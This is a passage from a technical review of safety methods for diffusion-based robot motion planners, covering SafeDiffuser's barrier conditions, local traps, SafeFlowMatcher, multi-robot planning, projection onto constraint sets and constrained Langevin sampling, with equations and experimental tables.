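The preprint addresses this gap with a probabilistic argument. Each step adds random noise, so an unsafe state near the boundary has some chance $p$ of jumping across it, after which it stays safe. Over $j$ remaining steps, the chance of at least one such jump is $1-(1-p)^j$, so Xiao and colleagues concluded that the plan is safe with "almost probability 1". The argument assumes that the state is already close to the boundary while many steps remain, and that $p$ does not decrease. But the noise shrinks towards the end of denoising, and the model may be pulling the state deeper into the unsafe region the whole time.

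The preprint's measurements agree with the weaker reading. The lowest values of $b$ were about $-2\times10^{-7}$ and $-5\times10^{-7}$ in the maze and $-6\times10^{-8}$ for Hopper. These values are the size of 32-bit rounding errors and would not matter to a robot, but they do not satisfy the theorem's "$\ge 0$".

The version that appeared in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, aims at a slightly smaller safe set. It replaces $b$ in the last term with $b - \gamma$, where $\gamma$ is a small positive margin:

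$$\nabla b^\top \nu^j_k + \varepsilon\big(b(\tau^j_k) - \gamma\big) \ge 0$$

The same exponential argument now applies to $V = \gamma - b$ and gives

$$b(\tau^0_k) \ \ge\ \gamma - \big(\gamma - b(\tau^N_k)\big)e^{-\varepsilon N}$$

The right-hand side is at least zero if $\gamma \ge |\gamma - b(\tau^N_k)|\,e^{-\varepsilon N}$, which is the condition in the theorem. The state may still not reach the margin, but it crosses the real boundary on the way, in a finite number of steps and without relying on the noise.

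For a state that starts at $b = -1$ with $\gamma = 0.01$, the theorem needs $0.01 \ge 1.01\,e^{-\varepsilon N}$, or

$$\varepsilon N \ge \ln 101 \approx 4.62$$

The value $-1$ is also the worst case in the maze, where $b$ is a sum of even powers minus 1, so it equals $-1$ at an obstacle's centre and is higher everywhere else. The published settings, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $N = 256$, easily meet the requirement. The margin $\gamma$ must be positive, since no finite $N$ would meet the requirement with $\gamma = 0$, but $\gamma = 0.01$ enlarges an elliptical obstacle by only about half a percent.

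### Local traps and the two relaxed versions

Xiao and colleagues call the version with a fixed margin the robust-safe diffuser. It enforces the barrier from the first denoising step, when neighbouring states are still independent random points, so state 40 may lie to the left of an obstacle and state 41 to the right. Both are safe, and the barrier condition keeps them safe from then on. As denoising pulls them together to form a continuous path, each stops at its own side of the obstacle, which leaves a jump as wide as the obstacle in the finished plan.

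This is the local trap, which Xiao and colleagues define as a state with $b(\tau_k) = 0$ whose distance from the previous state, $\|\tau_k - \tau_{k-1}\|$, exceeds a chosen threshold. A trapped plan still satisfies the theorem because the theorem constrains each state separately, not the distance between states.

The other two versions let states pass through obstacles early on. The relaxed-safe diffuser adds a slack variable $r$ to the constraint and penalizes its square in the objective:

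$$\nabla b^\top \nu^j_k + \varepsilon(b - \gamma) - w(j)\, r^j_k \ge 0, \qquad \text{cost } \|\nu^j - \hat\nu^j\|^2 + \|r^j\|^2$$

In the maze, the weight $w$ is 100 until ten steps remain and zero after that. While $w = 100$, a small $r$ makes up almost all of any shortfall, so for a gradient of length 1 the program makes only about one ten-thousandth of the full correction. The barrier therefore has almost no effect for 246 steps and becomes a hard constraint for the last ten, which is enough for the exponential bound to bring a state from $b = -1$ across the boundary.

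The time-varying-safe diffuser makes the obstacle grow. It requires $b(\tau^j_k) \ge \sigma(j)$, where $\sigma$ starts below the initial value of $b$ and rises to zero at the end of denoising. The condition gains a term for the speed at which the threshold moves:

$$\nabla b^\top \nu^j_k - \dot\sigma(j) + \alpha\big(b - \sigma(j)\big) \ge 0$$

In the maze, the obstacle has about 8 percent of its full radius ten steps before the end of denoising, 71 percent five steps before, and 99.7 percent at the last step. The theorem requires 100 percent, so the schedule used in the experiments falls slightly short.

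Xiao and colleagues recommend the robust version when all unsafe regions are convex and any overlapping ones form a convex union, arguing that such scenes have no traps. Their maze results cast doubt on this rule, because the robust version was trapped in every run even though both added obstacles were convex. A single convex obstacle can separate two neighbouring states.

### SafeDiffuser's own experiments

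The main test adds an ellipse and a superellipse (a rounded rectangle) as obstacles to the Large map of Maze2D. The training data does not avoid either obstacle. Xiao and colleagues ran each planner 100 times. The lowest value of $b$ is the worst over all runs, and the score is the normalized task reward. A lower negative log-likelihood means the plans fit the learned distribution better.

| Planner | Lowest $b$, ellipse | Lowest $b$, superellipse | Score | Negative log-likelihood | Time per step | Runs with ≥1 trapped point | Runs with ≥2 |
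|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser | −0.983 | −0.894 | 1.598 | 4.501 | 0.006 s | – | – |
| Classifier guidance | −0.789 | −0.979 | 0.384 | 6.962 | 0.053 s | – | – |
| Robust | 0.010 | 0.010 | 1.519 | 4.584 | 0.106 s | 100% | 100% |
| Relaxed | 0.010 | 0.010 | 1.557 | 4.434 | 0.107 s | 46% | 17% |
| Relaxed, closed form | 0.010 | 0.010 | 1.544 | 4.619 | 0.007 s | 36% | 16% |
| Relaxed, last 10 steps only | 0.010 | 0.010 | 1.527 | 4.571 | 0.011 s | 39% | 8% |
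| Time-varying | 0.003 | 0.003 | 1.543 | 4.533 | 0.107 s | 47% | 21% |

All the SafeDiffuser versions kept $b$ positive, with scores and likelihoods close to plain Diffuser's. The differences in likelihood are smaller than the spread between runs, about 0.5. Guidance neither kept $b$ positive nor stayed close to Diffuser's scores and likelihoods, though this version corrected only states already in violation. The planners in the previous section did far better with guidance on their own tasks, so the guidance baseline here was probably weak.

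The paper describes the relaxed and time-varying versions as free of local traps, but both were trapped in nearly half of the runs. The trap rates are also noisy. With two obstacles, the closed form and the solver solve the same program, yet the two measured trap rates for the relaxed version were 46 and 36 percent.

In a separate ablation, applying the barrier only at the last denoising step still left violations, while applying it at three steps was enough to prevent them. Xiao and colleagues used ten steps as a precaution.

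The paper does not make clear whether the values of $b$ describe planned or executed motion. The formula in the appendix takes the minimum over $x(t)$ during each run, which suggests executed states, but the accompanying text takes the minimum over $b(\tau_k)$, which suggests planned ones. Two details favour planned states. The lowest value exactly equals the margin of 0.010, and tracking errors would have shifted it. Another planner in the same test, a neural network with a built-in barrier, had a lowest value of 14 for the ellipse but scored −0.025, and Xiao and colleagues explain that it is safe in planning but works poorly in closed-loop control. Only the score clearly comes from closed-loop execution. The most cautious conclusion is that the experiments demonstrate plan-level safety.

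For the walking robots, the simple form of the ceiling constraint keeps the head below the ceiling, and the speed-dependent form requires a robot moving upwards quickly to stay further below it. On the simple form, Diffuser's worst constraint values were −9.4 for Walker2d and −2.2 for Hopper, and the robust version brought both to 0.000. It lowered the score from 0.346 to 0.312 on Walker2d and from 0.455 to 0.430 on Hopper, both within the spread between runs. In block stacking, where the constraints are the seven joint limits, the robust version raised the reward from 0.650 to 0.925. Xiao and colleagues suggest that respecting the joint limits prevents collisions in the physics simulator. The closed-form variant reached only 0.800, the same as guidance, though guidance still violated the limits.

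### What the guarantee assumes

The first assumption is that $b$ is known and differentiable. The maze obstacles are given by formulas, but a robot that sees obstacles through a camera has to construct $b$ first, and Xiao and colleagues leave learning it to future work. The gradient of $b$ must also be nonzero, but it vanishes at the centre of an obstacle, and the required velocity grows steeply near the centre. For a superellipse of unit size with $\varepsilon = 1$, a point a tenth of the way from the centre to the boundary needs a velocity of about 250 obstacle radii per unit of diffusion time.

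A full-unit step would move that point across the maze, which is one reason the proof assumes small steps. The exponential bound applies to continuous time, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their velocity estimate, computed from two successive arrays, may contain errors.

The program must also have a solution. The theorem proves that the plan is safe if the corrected steps satisfy the condition, but not that such steps exist. When two obstacles overlap, one constraint may require a state to move left at 0.1 while the other requires it to move right at 0.1, so no velocity satisfies both.

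Finally, the theorem covers only the listed states, and the lower-level controller that handles the motion between them needs its own barrier functions. This division is reasonable, but it brings back the difficulties that the move to diffusion time had removed. The lower-level controller needs a dynamics model and an input that the motors can deliver, and it cannot follow a plan that contains a jump. The paper reports no test of the two layers together.

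### Predicting first and correcting afterwards

SafeFlowMatcher (Yang et al., ICLR 2026) applies the barrier only in a separate phase after the planner has produced a path, so that early corrections cannot distort safe parts of the plan.

In the prediction phase, the planner samples a path without any constraint, usually in one large step. In the correction phase, the planner starts again from that path and follows

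$$\frac{d\tau_t}{dt} = a\,(1-t)\,v_t(\tau_t) + \Delta u_t, \qquad t \in [0,1]$$

where $a$ is a constant and $\Delta u_t$ is the smallest change that satisfies a barrier condition. The factor $1-t$ has a simple effect. In flow matching with straight paths, $(1-t)v_t$ equals the model's current estimate of the finished path minus the present one. The correction phase therefore pulls the path towards that estimate, and the one-step prediction error decays roughly as $e^{-at}$. Without the factor, the score fell as the number of correction steps grew. With $a = 2$, the value that Yang and colleagues chose, the pull leaves about 14 percent of the initial error, and values of 2.5 and above distorted the path.

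The barrier condition differs from SafeDiffuser's in one term. Besides a slack variable like the relaxed version's, it uses a fractional power of the distance to a margin $\delta$:

$$\nabla b^\top u_k + \varepsilon\,\text{sgn}(b-\delta)\,|b-\delta|^{\rho} \ge 0, \qquad 0 < \rho < 1$$

Let $V = \delta - b$ for an unsafe state. The condition gives $\dot V \le -\varepsilon V^\rho$, so $V^{1-\rho}$ falls at a constant rate of at least $\varepsilon(1-\rho)$ and hits zero after at most

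$$\frac{(\delta - b)^{1-\rho}}{\varepsilon(1-\rho)}$$

units of time from the moment the slack disappears. A linear term would only approach zero. However, the published settings do not use this bound. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, $\rho = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.01$, a state at $b = -1$ may take about 20 units of time, and the whole correction phase lasts one. The plans were safe anyway, with a lowest $b$ of 0.010 in 100 runs, so the constants in the code probably act on a different time scale from those in the theorem. In a sweep of 30 combinations of $\varepsilon$ and $\rho$, the planner produced unsafe points at two, both with the weakest $\varepsilon$, and traps at two with a strong $\varepsilon$ and the smallest $\rho$.

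Yang and colleagues also widen the definition of a local trap. They drop the requirement that $b(\tau_k) = 0$ and count any jump above the threshold, because an early correction can tear a path apart away from any boundary. Under this definition, and with two obstacles in the Large maze, they compared their planner with the relaxed SafeDiffuser, using closed-form solutions for both:

| Planner | Correction steps | Score | Runs with a trap | Time per plan |
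|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDiffuser, relaxed | 256 | 1.442 | 72% | 1.208 s |
| SafeFlowMatcher | 4 | 1.610 | 17% | 0.023 s |
| SafeFlowMatcher | 8 | 1.627 | 0% | 0.042 s |
| SafeFlowMatcher | 16 | 1.634 | 0% | 0.078 s |
| SafeFlowMatcher | 256 | 1.632 | 0% | 1.215 s |

Yang and colleagues report a fiftyfold speed-up with four denoising steps, but the trap rate at that setting is 17 percent. They describe the traps as mild oscillations at the boundary in paths that still reach the goal. With eight steps, the traps disappear and the planner is still about 29 times faster. Each step takes as long as a SafeDiffuser step, so the speed-up comes entirely from using fewer steps.

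SafeFlowMatcher's lower trap rate is partly due to its prediction phase. When Yang and colleagues skipped that phase and applied the relaxed barrier to the same flow model starting from pure noise, 12 percent of the runs were trapped and the score fell to 1.401. The prediction phase helps because it produces a nearly continuous path, in which neighbouring states are close together and receive similar corrections. With six obstacles, SafeDiffuser was trapped in all 100 runs and SafeFlowMatcher in none.

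A single prediction step does not work for every task. In block stacking, one prediction step followed by 999 correction steps produced a failed plan, and Yang and colleagues settled on 600 prediction steps and 400 correction steps. SafeFlowMatcher scored 0.76 on block stacking and SafeDiffuser scored 0.72, a difference within the spread. The gain on Hopper was much larger, from 0.435 to 0.917.

They write that their method enforces safety on the "executed path", but they measure $b$ at the waypoints of the generated path, so the result is again what this report calls plan-level safety.

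### Several robots at once

Ravish, Kushwaha and colleagues (2026), in *MA-SafeDiffuser*, extend SafeDiffuser to teams of robots that plan together. The safe set becomes an intersection. Every robot has barriers of its own for walls and boundaries, and every pair of robots shares one for the distance between them. For robots $a$ and $c$ with a shared barrier $b_{ac}$, the condition involves both of their denoising steps:

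$$\nabla_{a} b_{ac}^\top u_a + \nabla_{c} b_{ac}^\top u_c + \alpha(b_{ac}) \ge 0$$

A central computer can solve for all robots at once. The number of pairs grows quadratically, so eight robots need 28 such constraints. In the decentralized version, each robot solves its own smaller problem using predictions of where its neighbours are. The two robots in a pair split the term $\alpha(b_{ac})$ between them, in shares that add up to one, and each adds a safety margin. If the prediction error is at most $e$, a margin of

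$$\tfrac12\left(2L_{\nabla}\,u_{\max} + L_\alpha L_b\right)e$$

is enough, where $u_{\max}$ limits the size of a step and the constants $L$ limit how fast the barrier, its gradient and $\alpha$ can change. Adding the two robots' inequalities then gives the shared condition at their true positions. Unequal shares also help when two robots meet head-on and would otherwise both stop.

By default, the planner enforces these conditions only at the first state of the plan and relies on smoothing to extend the margin to later states. The theorem about the whole plan therefore depends on an extra measure, such as enforcing the barriers at every state for a few denoising steps. Enforcing them for only a few steps is weaker than SafeDiffuser's approach, which enforces them at all states until the end of denoising, because later steps can move an unconstrained state back into an obstacle. The design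 relies more on a second filter, which applies the same barrier conditions to each movement just before the robot makes it. Ravish and colleagues also explicitly assume that the program has a solution or that any slack in it vanishes by the end, an assumption that SafeDiffuser leaves implicit.

The tests used teams of two, four and eight robots in a maze of 36 rooms joined by narrow doors, over 700 time steps and three random seeds. The denoiser was mostly a hand-written rule that pulls plans towards a route through the doors. Every team reached its goals with and without the barriers.

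| Version | Robots | Violations with barriers | Violations without | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralized | 2 | 9.0 | 23.7 | 62% |
| Centralized | 4 | 11.3 | 42.7 | 73% |
| Centralized | 8 | 40.0 | 87.3 | 54% |
| Decentralized | 2 | 16.0 | 22.7 | 29% |
| Decentralized | 4 | 45.0 | 73.7 | 39% |
| Decentralized | 8 | 70.7 | 88.7 | 20% |

Ravish and colleagues summarize the reduction as 40 to 60 percent, but only one of the six rows falls in that range. When a small trained network replaced the hand-written rule, four robots had 62 violations instead of 125 over a longer run.

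These near-miss counts come from executed motion, so they are more informative than the minimum values in the other two papers, and they are not zero. Ravish and colleagues attribute the remaining near misses to robots that pass within a few centimetres of a wall. But the planner is supposed to keep a clearance of 0.11, and only clearances below 0.09 count as near misses, so there would have been none if the guarantee had held during these runs. The counts also leave out collisions between robots, although the pairwise barriers against them are the main addition to SafeDiffuser.

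## Projecting the trajectory onto the constraint set at each denoising step

Projection replaces a trajectory that breaks a constraint with the nearest one that satisfies it. It makes this correction in full at every denoising step, whereas the barrier condition in SafeDiffuser lets an unsafe state recover over several steps. After each projection, the model can use the remaining steps to fit the rest of the plan around the corrected part.

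### The projection operator

Let $\mathcal{Z}$ be the set of trajectories that satisfy every constraint. The projection of a trajectory $\tau$ is

$$\Pi_{\mathcal{Z}}(\tau) = \arg\min_{\tau' \in \mathcal{Z}} \|\tau' - \tau\|^2$$

Projection leaves a trajectory already in $\mathcal{Z}$ unchanged. If each constraint concerns only one state, the planner can project the states separately. For example, it moves a state $s$ inside a round obstacle with centre $c$ and radius $r$ straight outwards to $c + r\,(s-c)/\|s-c\|$. Constraints that link neighbouring states, such as a speed limit, require a solver that handles the whole trajectory at once.

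### Once at the end, or at every step

The simplest approach is to project the planner's finished trajectory onto the constraint set once. However, the projection minimizes squared distance, which treats all changes of equal size alike, regardless of how unlikely the resulting trajectory is under the model.

Take two neighbouring positions $x_1$ and $x_2$ on a line. Suppose the model learned that each has mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.95 because consecutive positions in the data lie close together. The planner samples $(0, 0)$, and a new constraint requires $x_1 \ge 1$. Projection gives $(1, 0)$, which contains a jump. The most likely pair that meets the constraint is $(1, 0.95)$. A planner that alternates small steps up the gradient of $\log p$ with projections reaches this pair, because the gradient for the second position is

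$$\frac{0.95\,x_1 - x_2}{1-0.95^2}$$

and pulls $x_2$ towards 0.95 while projection holds $x_1$ at 1.

The measured advantage of projecting at every denoising step varies. In the Avoiding task, Römer and colleagues compared it with projecting only after the last step, using a dynamics model in both versions. When both versions planned against a slightly smaller safe set to allow for model error, 98 percent of runs reached the finish line without a violation with projection at every step and 96 percent with projection only at the end, a difference of about three runs in 150. Projecting at every step also took less time to finish, 69 time steps instead of 79, though the spread was about 13 steps for each. Without the smaller safe set, the success rates were 49 percent with projection at every step and 32 percent with projection only at the end.

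### Projection as a form of guidance

Projection looks like a different kind of correction from guidance, but Römer and colleagues prove that the two are closely related. Their theorem assumes that $\mathcal{Z}$ is closed, meaning that it includes its own boundary, and convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its members stays inside it. It also assumes that every denoising step adds some noise, so $\sigma_i > 0$. Let $d(\tau, \mathcal{Z})$ be the distance from $\tau$ to the nearest member of $\mathcal{Z}$, and define the probability that a trajectory is safe by

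$$p(S \mid \tau, i) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{d(\tau,\mathcal{Z})^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right)$$

Then the guided denoising step is approximately

$$p(\tau^{i-1} \mid \tau^i, S) \approx \mathcal{N}\left(\Pi_{\mathcal{Z}}(\mu),\ \sigma_i^2 I\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the mean that the model predicts. The proof uses the guided step from the section on guidance, which shifts the mean by $\sigma_i^2 g$. For a closed convex set, the nearest point is unique, and the gradient of $\tfrac12 d^2$ is $\tau - \Pi_{\mathcal{Z}}(\tau)$. Therefore

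$$g = \frac{\Pi_{\mathcal{Z}}(\mu) - \mu}{\sigma_i^2}, \qquad \mu + \sigma_i^2 g = \Pi_{\mathcal{Z}}(\mu)$$

In other words, projecting the mean is guidance with a quadratic penalty whose stiffness, $1/\sigma_i^2$, rises as the noise shrinks.

The approximation here is rough. Suppose the boundary is flat and $\mu$ lies outside it by many times $\sigma_i$. The penalty then has the same curvature as the Gaussian, so their exact product peaks halfway between $\mu$ and the boundary, with half the variance. Guidance replaces the penalty with its tangent at $\mu$, which overestimates the shift and puts the mean on the boundary. This error makes the samples safer, but the theorem doesn't show that projection samples from the intended distribution.

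Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe (2026), in *Predict-Project-Renoise*, derive the correction that would. If $p^{\mathcal{Z}}$ is the distribution of noisy versions of safe trajectories only, then

$$\nabla \log p^{\mathcal{Z}}(\tau^i) = \nabla \log p(\tau^i) + \nabla \log P(\tau^0 \in \mathcal{Z} \mid \tau^i)$$

Researchers disagree about whether planners should project noisy trajectories at all. Critics argue that repeated projection biases the sampler and, in the extreme, collapses its samples onto the nearest safe points. Sampling from the planner's distribution conditioned on safety requires a correction that depends on the chance that the finished trajectory will be safe, whereas projection depends on how far the current noisy trajectory is from the constraint set.

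The nearest safe trajectory may also have very low probability under the model. In a toy example from *Joint Model-based Model-free Diffusion for Planning with Constraints* (2025), a new constraint leaves two separate safe regions, and only one of them overlaps the training data.

### Projecting after the noise

The theorem puts the mean on the boundary and then adds noise, which can push the trajectory back out. Near a flat boundary this happens to a state half of the time. If eight states sit on the boundary, all of them stay safe in only one case out of 256. A schedule whose last step adds no noise would avoid the problem, but not every schedule does this. Römer and colleagues therefore reverse the order:

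$$\tau^{i-1} = \Pi_{\mathcal{Z}}\left(\mu_\theta(\tau^i, i) + \sigma_i\,\epsilon\right), \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

Since projection is now the last operation, the finished plan lies in $\mathcal{Z}$ for any noise schedule.

Projection at each step also changes the distribution, because every sample that the noise would have moved outside the constraint set lands on its boundary. *Constrained Diffusers for Safe Planning and Control* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the effect by sampling from a two-dimensional Gaussian restricted to the outside of a circle. The projected samples gather on the circle, while samples from two gentler methods spread out. This matters for planning because a trajectory that touches an obstacle's edge leaves no room for tracking error.

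### What is lost when the set is not convex

Joint and speed limits usually give convex sets, but obstacle avoidance doesn't. A path to the left of a pillar and a path to the right are both safe, yet their average runs through the pillar.

If the safe set is not convex, a state may have more than one nearest safe point, and the gradient formula in the proof then fails. For example, at the centre of a round obstacle, every point on the edge is equally near. Projection moves two neighbouring states on either side of the centre to opposite sides of the obstacle, which is another way to produce a local trap.

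Finding the nearest point also becomes harder. An exact projection onto any closed, non-empty set still returns a safe trajectory, but a general solver improves a starting guess and may stop at a poor solution or an unsafe one. Römer and colleagues used such a solver for the obstacles in the Avoiding task, and it took about 80 milliseconds per action. In a narrow maze problem in *DiRecT* (2026), the solver IPOPT sometimes failed to find a safe trajectory within its 200-iteration limit, and the projection methods then returned unsafe plans.

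A planner can reduce this difficulty by projecting onto a convex region inside the safe set. *Motion Planning with Model-Based Diffusion via Constraint Optimization and Adaptive Scheduling* (2026) builds such a region around the current trajectory and solves a quadratic program over it. The program can include only the most violated pairs of obstacle and time step, which reduces computation but leaves the other pairs unchecked in that pass. The region also excludes safe trajectories on the far side of an obstacle.

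In *Simultaneous Multi-Robot Motion Planning with Projected Diffusion Models*, Liang, Christopher and colleagues (2025) keep the convex constraints (start points, goals and speed limits) as hard constraints inside the projection. They turn the non-convex ones, which keep robots away from obstacles and each other, into penalties whose weights rise while violations remain. They introduced this because standard projected diffusion, which two of them had developed a year earlier, was ineffective on "even simple problem instances" with several robots.

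### Projected Diffusion Models

Christopher, Baek and Fioretto (2024), in *Constrained Synthesis with Projected Diffusion Models*, presented that method as a general way to put hard constraints on generated data, including images and motion. Their starting point is Langevin sampling, which draws samples from a distribution by repeatedly climbing the gradient of its log-density and adding noise. At each noise level $i$, their sampler takes $M$ such steps and projects after each one:

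$$\tau \leftarrow \Pi_{\mathcal{Z}}\left(\tau + \gamma_i \nabla \log p(\tau) + \sqrt{2\gamma_i}\,\epsilon\right)$$

As the step size $\gamma_i$ falls towards zero, the noise becomes negligible and the update turns into gradient ascent on the log-density. Christopher and colleagues therefore describe sampling as an optimization problem that maximizes likelihood while keeping every intermediate array in $\mathcal{Z}$.

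Their main theorem is that, after enough steps at a noise level, an update from a projected sample ends no further from $\mathcal{Z}$ on average than an update from the unprojected sample. As the steps shrink, so does the distance left to correct, and the last projections barely change the sample. The analysis assumes that the set is convex and that the steps can reach a global optimum of the likelihood. The second assumption fits diffusion planners poorly, because they are useful precisely when the data contain several distinct routes. The output is guaranteed to satisfy the constraints only if the set is convex.

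To test projection with non-convex constraints, Christopher and colleagues generated paths on two maps with obstacles that appeared only at test time. They constrained the line segments between waypoints as well as the waypoints, whereas SafeDiffuser leaves the segments to a lower-level controller. Every projected path was free of collisions, compared with 77.1 and 53.3 percent of paths on the two maps for a diffusion model that received the obstacle positions as input. Path lengths were similar.

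Running a solver once on the conditional model's finished output gave the same success rates and path lengths as the model alone. The identical lengths suggest that the solver left the paths unchanged, so the result is weak evidence against a well-tuned final projection.

Each projected path took 383 seconds to generate, compared with 0.56 seconds without projection, because an interior-point solver ran on two CPU cores throughout sampling. Christopher and colleagues describe their implementation as unoptimized, and they did not test the paths on a robot. Römer and colleagues consider the method too slow for a controller that replans at every step.

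The choice of training loss may also matter. In image experiments, projection worked much worse with networks trained by the usual noise-prediction loss than with networks trained to match the gradient of the log-density. Diffuser uses noise prediction, but the problem may not carry over to trajectories, because Römer and colleagues successfully project the trajectories of planners that also use it.

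### Projecting planned states for a robot

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Trajectory-Level Diffusion Models* (Römer, Brunke and colleagues, 2024 robotics workshop) brought projection to a closed-loop planner. After each denoising step, the planner checks every planned state against every unsafe region and moves the state out of any region it is in. It treats planned actions the same way. For circles and rectangles, the move has a simple formula, and the planner needs no differentiable function $b$. One pass through the regions is enough only if they don't overlap, because otherwise moving a state out of one region could push it into another.

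The planner learned from 100,000 simulated trajectories with random actions and no obstacles, and a separate network steered it towards the goal. To save time, each new plan started from the previous one, shifted by one step and partly noised again. At first, some candidate plans passed an obstacle on one side and some on the other, but as the robot came closer, projection moved them all to one side.

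In 100 runs per setting, a simulated ground robot reached its goal 99 percent of the time without obstacles and 89 percent of the time with ten static and four moving obstacles. For a quadrotor, the rate fell from 90 to 63 percent. The projection guarantees that planned states are safe, so the failures had other causes, such as tracking error or running out of time.

Römer, Brunke and colleagues expected the remaining denoising steps to correct any errors that projection introduced into a plan's dynamics. They argued that models that generate a sample in a single step cannot make such corrections. In the later Avoiding experiments, the remaining steps did not correct the errors, so Römer, von Rohr and Schoellig added the dynamics to the projection as an equality constraint.

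### Denoising as constrained Langevin sampling

Constrained Diffusers, the method of Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, imposes constraints on the distribution of trajectories instead of on each sample. It starts by writing a denoising step as a Langevin step:

$$\tau^{i-1} = \tau^i + \frac{\beta_i}{2}\nabla\log p(\tau^i) + \sqrt{\beta_i}\,z, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

The theory describes an idealized sampler whose step differs from the ordinary denoising step. For small $\beta_i$, the ordinary step moves the mean by about $\beta_i\left(\tfrac12\tau^i + \nabla\log p(\tau^i)\right)$, which matches the idealized step only where $\nabla\log p(\tau^i) = -\tau^i$, as for pure noise.

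Let $g(\tau) \le 0$ mean that $\tau$ is safe. The aim is to find the distribution $q$ closest to the learned $p$ whose average violation is not positive:

$$\min_q\ \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim q}[g(\tau)] \le 0$$

Here KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much $q$ differs from $p$. A constraint on the average of $g$ permits some unsafe samples if others are safe enough. Replacing $g$ with $\max(0, g)$ prevents this, but that function has a corner, so Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also suggest the smooth version $g/(1+e^{-g})$. This version is negative for safe trajectories, so they can still offset some violations. For example, a trajectory with $g = -1.3$ contributes about $-0.28$, enough to offset one with $g = 0.45$.

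**Projected update.** The planner applies $\Pi_{\mathcal{Z}}$ to the Langevin step, as in Projected Diffusion Models.

**Primal–dual update.** The planner keeps a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$, which acts as a price on violations, and updates it along with the trajectory:

$$\tau^{i-1} = \tau^i + \frac{\beta_i}{2}\big(\nabla\log p(\tau^i) - \lambda_i\nabla g(\tau^i)\big) + \sqrt{\beta_i}\,z$$

$$\lambda_{i-1} = \max\big(0,\ \lambda_i + \eta\,\mathbb{E}[g(\tau^i)]\big)$$

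This is guidance with a weight that adjusts itself. In the earlier one-dimensional example, where the model's inward force is $0.4 - d$, a multiplier pushes outwards with force $\lambda$ at any depth $d$. The multiplier rises while $d$ is positive and settles at $\lambda = 0.4$, where $d = 0$. The designer no longer has to know the strength of the model's force in advance.

**Augmented Lagrangian update.** This version adds a quadratic penalty with weight $\rho$ and a slack variable $s \ge 0$, which absorbs any spare safety margin so that the penalty does not drag safe trajectories to the boundary:

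$$\tau^{i-1} = \tau^i + \frac{\beta_i}{2}\Big(\nabla\log p(\tau^i) - \big(\lambda_i + \rho_i(\mathbb{E}[g(\tau^i)] + s_i)\big)\nabla g(\tau^i)\Big) + \sqrt{\beta_i}\,z$$

$$s_i = \max\big(0,\ -\mathbb{E}[g(\tau^i)] - \lambda_i/\rho_i\big), \qquad \lambda_{i-1} = \lambda_i + \rho_i\big(\mathbb{E}[g(\tau^i)] + s_i\big)$$

After each step the planner multiplies $\rho$ by a constant greater than 1.

### Barrier constraints in planning time

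For control tasks, Constrained Diffusers uses a discrete-time barrier condition between neighbouring planned states:

$$b(s_{k+1}) \ge (1-\alpha)\,b(s_k), \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1$$

Unlike SafeDiffuser's barrier, this one limits how fast the planned motion approaches the boundary. With $\alpha = 0.85$, if one state is 1 m from an obstacle, the next must be at least 0.15 m away. With $\alpha = 1$, the condition only requires the next state to be safe.

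Each state appears in two of these conditions. The condition with the previous state pushes it away from the obstacle, and the condition with the next state pushes it closer, so that the robot approaches the obstacle more slowly between this state and the next. After denoising, a small network computes the action that leads from the current state to the next planned one, and the robot replans after each action.

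### Conditions for convergence

The proofs treat denoising as an infinitely long process in which the step sizes add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number. Each update has further requirements:

- The projected update needs a bounded $\log p$ with a Lipschitz gradient, meaning that the gradient cannot change abruptly, and steps no larger than the inverse of its Lipschitz constant. The theorem says that the samples approach a stationary point.
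- The primal–dual update needs Lipschitz gradients for both $\log p$ and $g$, a drift that pulls distant samples back, and a multiplier that changes much more slowly than the trajectory. It then converges to a local optimum that satisfies the average constraint.
- The augmented Lagrangian update needs to start near an optimum, with twice-differentiable functions, linearly independent constraint gradients and $\rho$ growing to infinity.

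The first proof measures convergence by $G = \tfrac{2}{\beta_i}(\tau^i - \tau^{i-1})$ and drops a term because the noise averages to zero. This is an error because $\tau^{i-1}$ depends on that noise. Away from the boundary, noise alone contributes $4D/\beta_i$ to the average of $\|G\|^2$, where $D$ is the number of entries in the array. This contribution grows as the steps shrink, so the argument supports only a version without noise.

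The experiments also use a finite number of steps, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't guarantee that every sample is safe.

### Results of Constrained Diffusers

The table gives total violations, averaged over ten random environments. The constraint is an ellipse to avoid in the maze, a limit on joint speed for Hopper and Swimmer (a simulated swimming robot), and a moving obstacle for the rolling ball.

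| Planner | Maze Large, planned | Hopper, planned | Hopper, executed | Swimmer, planned | Swimmer, executed | Ball, executed | Time per step, maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser | 12.400 | 2.55 | 2.61 | 8.38 | 1.12 | 2.20 | 0.0022 s |
| SafeDiffuser | 0.000 | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.65 | 1.13 | 0.2219 s |
| Projected | 0.000 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.61 | 1.01 | 0.0083 s |
| Primal–dual | 0.069 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.0028 s |
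| Augmented Lagrangian | 0.033 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.0029 s |

Projection removed every planned violation, and the multiplier methods removed more than 96 percent of them with little extra computation. When the plans were executed, the ranking changed on two of the three tasks. On Swimmer, the projected plans had no violations but removed only about half of the executed ones, while the primal–dual plans, which were slightly unsafe, removed almost all of them. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues attribute this to primal–dual plans staying closer to the expert data, where the network that computes the actions is more accurate. On Hopper, projection had fewer executed violations, although the difference is about the size of the spread.

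In the ball task, a smaller barrier parameter $\alpha$ should keep the ball farther from the constraint boundary. Lowering it from 0.8 to 0.3 cut the projected planner's violation rate from 36.0 to 25.8 percent but raised the primal–dual planner's from 2.2 to 10.4 percent. The table shows each method at its better setting.

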